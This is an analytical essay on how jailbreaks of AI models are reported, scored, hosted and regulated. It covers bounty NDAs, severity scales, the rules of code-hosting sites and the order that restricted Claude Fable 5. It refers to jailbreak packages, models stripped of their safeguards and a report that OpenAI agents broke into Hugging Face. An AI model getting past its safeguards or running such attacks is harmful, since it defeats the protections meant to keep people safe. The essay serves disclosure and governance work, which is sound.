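One jailbreak often works on several companies' models, so a researcher may need to tell many developers. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, someone who finds a vulnerability in several AI services should send a separate report to each organisation. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in the forms to tell a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Lent and colleagues add that a team can easily test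 its attack on more models, but someone still has to write to each model's developer.

It is also harder to tell when a developer has repaired the flaw. In June 2026 Amazon researchers got past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which led the US government to restrict the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also stops harmless coding requests more often. That figure covers only the reported technique, so a researcher who had agreed to hold back an attack until the flaw was repaired couldn't be sure when to release it.

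An open model may have nobody to fix it. Lent and colleagues suggest emailing the model's authors or opening an issue (a post that reports a problem) on GitHub or Hugging Face. Issues are normally public, though, so describing the attack in one would reveal it to everyone at once.

In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argue for similar reasons that machine learning needs its own version of coordinated disclosure. Their version would also cover flaws unrelated to security.

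### What EasyJailbreak's authors promised

An attack library raises a further problem, because most of what it contains is already public. In EasyJailbreak's ethics statement, Zhou and colleagues endorse responsible disclosure (an older name for the same practice), "ensuring that developers have the opportunity to mitigate vulnerabilities before public dissemination". They tested ten models from seven institutions. In the main text of their paper, they don't report telling any of the seven before releasing the package, though they may have done so.

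The team could reply that it had nothing to disclose because the attacks came from other researchers' work, and a developer who followed the field could already have known about them. Any duty to give developers advance notice would fall on the people who invented the attacks.

But developers may not have known that two of the attacks had worked on GPT-3.5 every time in the team's tests, or when anyone would be able to run all the attacks with a few lines of code. With a month's notice and an early copy of the package, OpenAI could have run the attacks on its own models and tried to block whatever still worked. Giving that notice would have been little trouble for the team, since nobody was waiting for the package to fix an urgent problem.

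The statement also promises "vigilant monitoring and iterative updates", but the project appears to have gone dormant about a year after the paper.

A written policy would make such promises easier to check. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, a group that evaluates AI systems, gives developers advance notice of a flaw if criminals could soon use it to cause real harm, a specific fix is feasible, and people widely agree that the flaw is undesirable. The policy covers universal jailbreaks but treats most problems with a model's behaviour separately. AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluators, requires them to publish such a policy.

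### Where can a researcher send a jailbreak?

Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that in August 2024 no technology company had a formal way of paying outsiders who found safety flaws in its chatbot's answers, though Anthropic was starting to test one. Two years later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that most developers still have no proper channel for reporting jailbreaks, that existing programmes stop people from publishing what they find, and that companies grade the reports in private.

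By their account, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bounty programmes that pay people to report jailbreaks that get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability reporting programmes they have.

SpaceXAI's bounty terms direct people to an email address. Barton-Cooper wrote to it in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

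Google leaves jailbreaks out on the grounds that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines, so it relies on the reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these. One is a thumbs-down with a label such as "Offensive/Unsafe", which brings no acknowledgement. The other is a form for reporting unlawful content, with no guarantee of action. Neither has a place to describe how the jailbreak works. This seems inconsistent with Google's reasoning, since people planning a long-term fix would presumably want to know the method.

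*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which separately reviewed Google's rules, partly supports their account. It found that Google's programme accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack and sends reports of harmful content elsewhere. A researcher has to read the rules closely to find out which attacks are accepted.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) confirms most of what Barton-Cooper and Gleave say about the company. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may tell people that they took part, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones". Anthropic grades reports with an internal rubric, at its sole discretion, and pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak.

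They say the bounty covers all four kinds of weapon, but Anthropic says on the page that it is primarily interested in biological threats. Someone with a jailbreak for chemical weapons may therefore have even fewer options than they suggest.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote OpenAI terms that place "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under an NDA. If OpenAI applies that literally, participants can't publish even a general account of what went wrong.

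### Are the confidentiality terms too broad?

Anthropic says the NDA is meant to protect the programme's confidentiality. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that a jailbreak published too early could help someone do serious harm. They object that the NDAs have no end date, whereas a normal embargo lasts a few months and lets the researcher warn other affected companies in the meantime. They think the current terms protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public.

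This is a fair objection to a permanent ban, but some secrecy may still be useful after a repair. If a new classifier blocks only the reported version of a jailbreak, the full prompt could still help someone write a version that works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal allows for this by having researchers keep the prompts and harmful answers private, while letting them describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. Researchers could also tell governments and any other developer whose model has the same weakness.

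The present terms are hardest to defend where they restrict researchers from telling other developers. Anthropic asks people who find ordinary vulnerabilities to report them to every affected company, but its jailbreak NDA bars participants from telling anyone outside the programme without permission. A universal jailbreak is at least as likely as a website bug to affect a competitor. In its bounty policy, Anthropic also supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities, provided they follow the disclosure guidelines of HackerOne, which hosts the bounty programme.

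Developers can pass reports to each other. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argues for this, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use it.

They also suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from answering reports, because a record that a company knew of a danger could later help someone prove negligence. This might explain SpaceXAI's silence, but it's also possible that nobody was checking the inbox.

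Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object to private grading. They argue that a company that boasts about how well its model resists attacks has a reason to rate a successful attack as minor, and the person who reported it can't check the rating without seeing the rubric. They want companies to publish their rubrics and let an independent expert hear appeals. Both look for jailbreaks themselves, so they know the current terms first-hand but would also benefit from better ones.

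Software flaws still have a more settled market. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised its payout in November for exceptional critical findings in its bug bounty, which covers software vulnerabilities.

### A more open programme and a severity scale

Anthropic announced a different kind of programme on 30 June 2026, along with its repair of Fable 5. Under the terms Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe, anyone can report a jailbreak that gets cyberattack help from Fable 5, and they don't have to sign an NDA. Researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they can tell other developers. The programme is close to ordinary coordinated disclosure, but it pays nothing and covers only one kind of harm on one model.

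Anthropic is also drafting a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its argument is that developers have no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments have no agreed way to decide when to step in. In the draft that Anthropic published in July, a jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes:

- capability gain, or how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
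- breadth, or how many different offensive tasks it works on
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique

The total determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The company can raise the level afterwards, for example if a fix is unlikely soon, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

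A jailbreak's level depends on when it is scored. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw before then, so the jailbreak would have been severe. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that produced the same answer today would get CJS-0.

Release can also raise the level, because a public technique gets the full score for discoverability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero. A developer who scores a private report may therefore give it a lower level than it will deserve after release. Researchers can avoid this by telling the developer what they plan to release and when, so that the developer can work out the level both before and after release.

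### The same attack as a paper and as a package

Ben Hayum's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, proposes that two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, should receive reports of jailbreaks. The two bodies would reproduce each attack, test it on other companies' models, rate its severity and decide how to disclose it to the public safely.

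The fourth axis, diffusion, measures how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. It ranges from jailbreaks known to a single sophisticated team, to methods shared among moderately skilled groups, to openly published techniques, and finally to openly published prompts.

Suppose a team finds a multi-turn jailbreak that gets a model to help with many kinds of cyberattack. Most of the help is available elsewhere. The team first publishes a paper that explains the idea but omits the prompts. Six months later, it releases a package that writes and sends the prompts.

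| CNAS axis | Before publication | After the paper | After the package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universality | many requests in one field | the same | the same |
| Depth | conversation of several turns | the same | the same |
| Unlocks | mostly available elsewhere | the same | the same |
| Diffusion | one skilled team | technique published | close to prompt published |

Only diffusion changes. The CNAS scale has no separate step for a package, but this one belongs near the top because anyone who installs it can produce working prompts without understanding the paper. A package that needed expensive hardware would belong lower.

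How long researchers should wait between publishing the paper and releasing the package depends on the attack. If AI agents can easily rebuild the attack from the paper, the package may let few additional people use it. If the attack is elaborate, the package could still let many more people use it.

Under Anthropic's draft, the paper alone would earn the full score for discoverability. The package would have to be counted under ease of weaponization, because it removes most of the work between knowing the technique and using it. Two scorers could disagree on that second score, because the draft doesn't specify whether to rate the technique or the software available for it.

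The same reasoning applies to EasyJailbreak. Its release could hardly have changed the universality or depth of the attacks, but it increased their diffusion, and developers needed to hear about that in advance.

### Other ways to score a jailbreak

0DIN, a programme run by Mozilla that collects reports of AI flaws, publishes its formula. In 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the score out of 10 is

10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.3*R* + 0.3*F*)

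where *V* is the share of tested vendors affected, *M* is the share of models, *R* is the share of harmful subjects the jailbreak works on, and *F* is the average fidelity of the answers. A jailbreak that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and has an average fidelity of 80% scores 6.95.

Anyone can check that sum, unlike a score from a private rubric. The formula also accounts for multiple developers, since each extra vendor out of five adds half a point even if the number of models stays the same. But it has no term for how widely an attack has spread, so a secret jailbreak would get the same score as one that anybody could install from PyPI.

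In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released the first version of its own framework. In *Explained*, Kumari describes it as a common method for measuring attempts to get past a model's cybersecurity safeguards, and lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the Forum's members. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, Ferreira (2026) compares it to CVSS, the standard scale for software flaws, and reports that it covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. With a shared scale, it should be easier to notice when two companies rate the same jailbreak differently. The scale doesn't determine who does the rating, though, and a company can still score its own model's failures too low.

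### One report for many developers

FLARE-AI, which its developers released as a demonstration on 1 July 2026, is an attempt to spare researchers from filling in a dozen separate forms. Longpre and colleagues first compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, only three systems accepted anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Most forms didn't ask for everything a developer needs, such as the model's version and whether the person reporting the flaw used the model through a website or an API.

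A person using FLARE-AI answers a few questions about the type of problem and then sees only the fields that apply. Six fields are required. The software produces a report in a standard format and suggests which developers, databases and security bodies should get it. The person can choose which of them to send it to, or download the report and send it privately.

One option is to report the attack to CERT/CC through VINCE. CERT/CC could handle a jailbreak that affects eight companies the way it handles a software flaw that affects eight vendors, and its staff are used to getting competitors to agree on a disclosure date. However, each additional recipient could leak the attack, and the first company to announce a repair might reveal it to people attacking the other seven.

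Zhu and colleagues say that, for now, the demonstration system delivers reports to only a few organisations that have agreed to receive them. Researchers still have to contact other organisations directly, and submitting a form cannot make a company act on a report.

### Protection for people who report

A researcher who tells a developer about a jailbreak also admits to having made the model produce forbidden output. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that producing such output breaks the developers' usage policies. The developer could close the researcher's account or, in principle, sue.

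A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who test a system in good faith and follow stated rules. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025), 34 authors from machine learning, law, security and other fields call on AI developers to give independent researchers this protection and to build better ways of reporting flaws.

Researchers have limited protection. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has advised prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Lent and colleagues note that this is only a guideline, so the research may still be unlawful. The guideline also doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or suspending their accounts, and even researchers who only use a model as a judge can have their accounts suspended.

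Some companies have safe harbours for ordinary security research, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that these may not cover jailbreaks, which the same programmes often exclude. They don't name any developer that clearly protects jailbreak testing in general. Anthropic offers partial protection through its bounty, which gives accepted participants a free version of the model for "authorized red-teaming activities". That permission doesn't cover rejected applicants, or a student who runs a published attack package on an ordinary account and finds that it still works.

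## What can hosting sites and governments restrict?

Researchers don't need anyone's approval to upload an attack tool. Afterwards, the hosting site can take the files down, and a government may be able to prosecute the researchers or restrict the model they attacked. Most researchers in this field use GitHub, PyPI or Hugging Face, which have quite different rules.

### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

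In March 2021 a security researcher uploaded a proof of concept (code that demonstrates a flaw by exploiting it) to GitHub. It targeted ProxyLogon, a set of flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email servers that Chinese state-backed groups were already using to break into servers around the world. GitHub removed the code. The Hacker News' *GitHub updates policy to remove exploit* (2021) describes the widespread criticism that followed.

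Many people accused GitHub of acting on behalf of its owner, Microsoft. According to TechRadar's *GitHub reveals cunning plan to identify malware and exploits hosted on platform*, GitHub replied that its rules already banned exploit code for any flaw that attackers were currently using. SecurityWeek reported that critics knew of similar exploits for other companies' products that GitHub had left up, but other experts knew of some it had removed.

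GitHub then asked the public for comments in *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (2021). Its first draft banned any exploit "in support of ongoing and active attacks". This didn't settle the original argument, because a researcher's demonstration could arguably support an attack if criminals read it. People objected in a public pull request, and five weeks later GitHub announced the revised rules in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021).

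GitHub now allows dual-use research into vulnerabilities, malware and exploits, and assumes that the people who post it mean well. It bans using its site to directly support unlawful attacks that cause "technical harms", such as downtime, data loss or physical damage. If a dual-use project is very widely abused, GitHub may restrict it to stop an attack that is using GitHub to distribute the code. It usually makes people log in to see the files, and removes them only as a last resort. Restrictions are temporary where feasible, and owners can appeal.

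Under these rules, GitHub would probably have left the Exchange exploit up unless attackers were fetching it from GitHub during their break-ins. The same applies to tools such as HexStrike AI. GitHub is even less likely to remove a jailbreak package, because its list of technical harms doesn't include the phishing emails or defamatory articles it could help produce.

GitHub recommends that owners of potentially harmful research put a warning in the project's description and give a contact for complaints, but it requires neither. JailbreakBench could therefore keep 940 successful jailbreak answers on the site without a warning. GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) applies the same reasoning to software for making deepfakes, arguing that shared code always has some educational value.

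### PyPI's stricter wording

PyPI based its policy on GitHub's and credits it, but changed the part on research. PyPI's policy bans direct support for unlawful attacks and adds that "this includes dual-use content", including content for research into vulnerabilities, malware or exploits. PyPI explains that people use it mainly to install and run code, "and not for research". GitHub takes the same view of npm, its own package index for JavaScript.

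The sentence could mean either that a research tool gets no special protection if someone uses it to attack people through PyPI, or that PyPI doesn't accept dual-use research tools at all. On the second reading, EasyJailbreak, PyRIT and garak would be at risk. All three have been on PyPI for a long time, which suggests that the administrators prefer the first reading or that nobody has asked them to apply the second.

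Two other PyPI clauses could affect attack packages. One bans code that uses obfuscation to hide what it does, which shouldn't affect honest researchers. The other bans using the index to spread abuse on other platforms, and a company whose chatbot is the target might argue that a jailbreak package does this.

PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved* (2024) describes a button on each package's page that lets anyone with a PyPI account report the package as malware, which previously required an email. PyPI can remove the package and suspend or close its owner's account. Under PyPI's policy, these actions are permanent and there is "no basis to reverse" them, so a research team whose package was removed by mistake would have no formal appeal.

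### Hugging Face

Hugging Face's current content policy dates from 10 April 2025, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page from ConductAtlas, which monitors companies' terms. The policy bans content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". The clause, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, makes no exception for research.

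This wording is hard to apply to a site full of language models, because any good coding model can generate malicious code if someone gets past its safeguards. The policy also bans phishing and defamatory content, which would seem to rule out many successful jailbreak answers. Even so, Chao and colleagues posted 300 prompts and responses there for testing judges. Hugging Face can decide case by case. ConductAtlas notes that the company can also moderate machine-learning content outside the listed categories, under a clause that sets no criteria.

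To report a repository on Hugging Face, a user chooses a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and writes a description. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, the report opens a public discussion. This discussion helps people see how the company handles complaints, but it also draws attention to the files while they are still available.

Hugging Face has the most developed system for gated access. According to its *Gated datasets* page, the owner of a gated dataset gets each applicant's contact details and can add questions, such as where they work. The site approves every request automatically unless the owner switches to manual review, so the default setting records who took the data without restricting access.

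| | GitHub | PyPI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use research | allowed | unclear | no exception in the malicious-code clause |
| Who can complain | anyone affected, to the owner or GitHub | logged-in users | users, in a public discussion |
| Usual penalty | login requirement, removal as a last resort | removal, or loss of the account | removal, or loss of the account |
| Appeal | yes | no | yes |
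| Restricted access | private repositories | none | gated repositories |

### A model that Hugging Face removed

In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3, a leading open-weight model, that its developer had advertised for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported the removal in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* and found that many similar models were still on the site. The removed model was a tool for attacking computers rather than a jailbreak, but people adapt such models for much the same reason they use jailbreaks, which is to get answers the original model would refuse.

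The same developer still had other models on the site, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of that report. One was another version of GLM-5.3, which supposedly refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. A different developer claimed to have successfully tested a GLM-5.3 model on writing ransomware and keyloggers (programs that record what someone types).

These cases suggest that Hugging Face may remove models more for how they are described than for what they can do, in which case developers could avoid removal by changing the description. The developer openly advertised the removed model as offering help with attacks, and described its other GLM-5.3 model, which stayed up, only as refusing very little. But another model with "CyberStrike-OffSec" in its label also stayed up, so Hugging Face may not have reviewed most of these models.

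The number of such models would make a full review difficult. In July, Stokel-Walker counted more than 6,500 with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", a term for models with their safety training removed. In late September, the British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism found more than 29,000 repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. The two counts probably used different methods, so comparing them doesn't show how the number changed over the summer.

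Tech Against Terrorism scored models out of 100 on how consistently they refused to help a terrorist. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97, and an abliterated version, which had its safety training stripped out, scored about 3. The test didn't measure whether anyone could have acted on the answers. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the group found no evidence that terrorists or extremists were using the models.

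People also disagree about whether Hugging Face should remove these models. 何 reports that Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a program that removes safeguards, attributes most of the demand to legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a security expert, accepts that professionals can use such models to investigate vulnerabilities but sees clear risks in giving them away. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't justify the risks, partly because developers lose control of a model once they release it. Andrew Arditi, an AI researcher, wants a compromise that would let people study how to customise a model without removing nearly all of its safeguards.

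### Copies and mirrors

Flick's point about losing control applies to anything people can download. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that after image-generating models disappeared from another site, Civitai, archivists uploaded copies to Hugging Face and built a separate website for finding them. Visitors could enter a model's name, old address or hash and get a link to one or more mirrors (copies kept elsewhere).

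A model's hash stays the same if someone renames the model and moves it to another site, so hosts can use hashes to find and block exact copies. However, a small edit to the model changes the hash and evades the block.

Attack packages are easy to copy, and other frameworks may already include the attack. GitHub says it does not use its restrictions to permanently remove a dual-use project, or copies of it, from the site.

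Removal still makes an attack harder to find. If PyPI removes a package, the usual install command stops working, and so do tutorials that rely on it. An experienced attacker would look for a copy, but a beginner might give up or install a malicious imitation. Removal works best when the harm depends on the original location. For example, PyPI stopped new installations of the malicious LiteLLM versions by quarantining them. Removing a web page doesn't affect jailbreak prompts that people have already saved from it.

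### Hugging Face and Nvidia

In September 2026 Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion. It promised to keep the site open to models from every developer and not to require people to use Nvidia's chips. Hugging Face hosted more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets at the time.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is not yet complete. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027, and that the US Department of Justice has asked whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a major channel for distributing AI. ConductAtlas had recorded no change to the content policy by 21 October. The removal of the GLM-5.3 model came after the announcement, but the reports do not connect the removal to Nvidia.

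Hugging Face has changed its security more than its content rules. Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source* reports that the company has expanded its monitoring, tightened control of its network and begun replacing administrators' access tokens more often. The changes followed a series of attacks on AI platforms, including one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, the company's head of public policy, fears that repeated attacks could push open platforms to restrict access.

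Hosting platforms could let only verified members publish models. This would make it easier to trace whoever uploaded an attack tool, but harder for independent researchers and hobbyists to take part. Anyone can currently download most models on Hugging Face without an account.

After the sale, Hugging Face could face the suspicion that GitHub faced in 2021. If it removed an attack on one of Nvidia's models, people would want to know whether it treated attacks on competitors' models the same way. Nvidia also owns garak, so it has reasons to keep research tools available. A public record of removals, with the reason for each, would help outsiders judge whether the site was applying its rules evenly.

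### Laws on attack software

Hosting sites can only remove files, but governments can fine or imprison people. The relevant laws in the United States, Britain and Germany are mostly about breaking into computers, and it isn't always clear how they apply to jailbreaks.

The US Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, control some software that creates, delivers or directs "intrusion software". Roughly, intrusion software evades a computer's monitoring or defeats its protections to take or change data, or to make a program run instructions supplied from outside. A tool that breaks into servers may fit this definition, but a package for getting a chatbot to write a phishing email probably doesn't.

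The export regulations generally don't apply to published software, which means software made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for example by posting it on an open website. Controlled software that isn't public can need a licence even if the exporter means no harm. One exception to the licence requirement doesn't apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the software on a system without permission from the system's owner.

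If a team gates its files and forbids people to share them, the files may no longer count as published. Any files covered by export controls might then need a licence, even though the team could have posted them openly without one. This won't matter for most jailbreak data, because the controls probably don't cover it.

In Britain, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply an "article" intending someone to use it for a computer crime under the act, such as unauthorised access. An article can be a program or data. It is also an offence to supply one while believing that someone is likely to use it that way, even if the supplier doesn't want them to. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

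The second offence is more worrying for researchers, because anyone who releases an attack package knows that some users may be criminals. But the offence requires a belief that misuse is likely, not just possible, and the misuse must be a crime under that act. It is debatable whether jailbreaking a chatbot is unauthorised access, because the user normally has permission to send it requests but not to obtain forbidden answers. The case against someone who supplied a tool for breaking into servers would be much simpler.

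Section 202c of the German criminal code makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to prepare to spy on or intercept data by producing, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit such an offence. In 2009, after people who worked with security tools complained that the section made their work risky, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found that it covers only programs developed or modified with the intention of committing such offences, not every program that could be used for them. This protects most dual-use tools, including their use in authorised tests.

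Neither the British nor the German provision mentions AI, so a court would have to decide how each applies to a jailbreak package. In both countries, the stated purpose of a release could matter. Describing a package as "for offensive cyber operations" would be worse for the author than documenting it for authorised testers, although a disclaimer wouldn't protect someone who privately intended a crime.

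### The Claude Fable 5 order

The US government has used its export powers to restrict access to an AI model, but not to restrict a published jailbreak. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of its Mythos model, which is very good at hacking. Within days, officials received reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it and obtained information useful for cyberattacks. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department restricted access when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable the model.

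Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduced Anthropic's statement and followed what happened that evening. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. The order suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic decided it had to switch both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

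Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute. It first failed at 9:59 pm, just over four and a half hours after the order arrived. CNAS describes the order as the first use of these powers to restrict an AI model.

The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of its security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, one that did not work across many kinds of request. The company had watched a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor flaws that were already public. Anthropic said other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak.

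Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report and largely agreed. She told The Atlantic that the researchers had gotten help finding and fixing bugs, and that this was the model "working as intended" for people defending their software. She also argued that Anthropic couldn't remove the ability without making Fable 5 worse at repairing code.

Her assessment is useful because she had seen the report, but she got the report from Anthropic (she said the company wasn't paying her). The government did not publish its own assessment, so most of the public evidence about severity came from one side of the dispute. That evidence suggests the jailbreak was fairly minor, but officials may have known of something worse.

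Officials had little reason to expect Fable 5 to resist every jailbreak. CNAS notes that, according to Anthropic's documentation, the UK AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Personal relations may have mattered too. Willison quotes an Axios report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that the dispute might come down to Anthropic's attitude. This is weak evidence because the source was anonymous.

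Members of Anthropic's security and safeguards teams were due to meet the Commerce Department on 15 June. When CNAS published its analysis on 26 June, talks were continuing and Fable 5 was still offline. On 30 June Anthropic announced it was redeploying the model with its new classifier, which also blocked a larger number of harmless coding requests, the kind of problem Moussouris had warned about.

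CNAS wants the government to match its response to the severity of a jailbreak. The options range from fixing the single jailbreak, to changing safeguards more broadly and checking users' identities, to cutting off public access. In the Fable 5 case, customers lost access before the two sides agreed on how serious the problem was.

The order also affected how Anthropic handles reports. People can report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 without signing the non-disclosure agreement that Anthropic requires for its weapons bounty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this difference is due to outside pressure rather than the size of the risk. The timing fits their explanation, since Anthropic announced the cyber programme along with the repair.

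The order restricted who could use the models but didn't stop anyone from publishing the jailbreak. By 16 June Moussouris had publicly described the researchers' approach, while customers still couldn't use Fable 5. The order worked quickly because the model ran on servers Anthropic controlled. A similar order about GLM-5.3 could make companies stop hosting it but wouldn't switch off the copies people had already downloaded.
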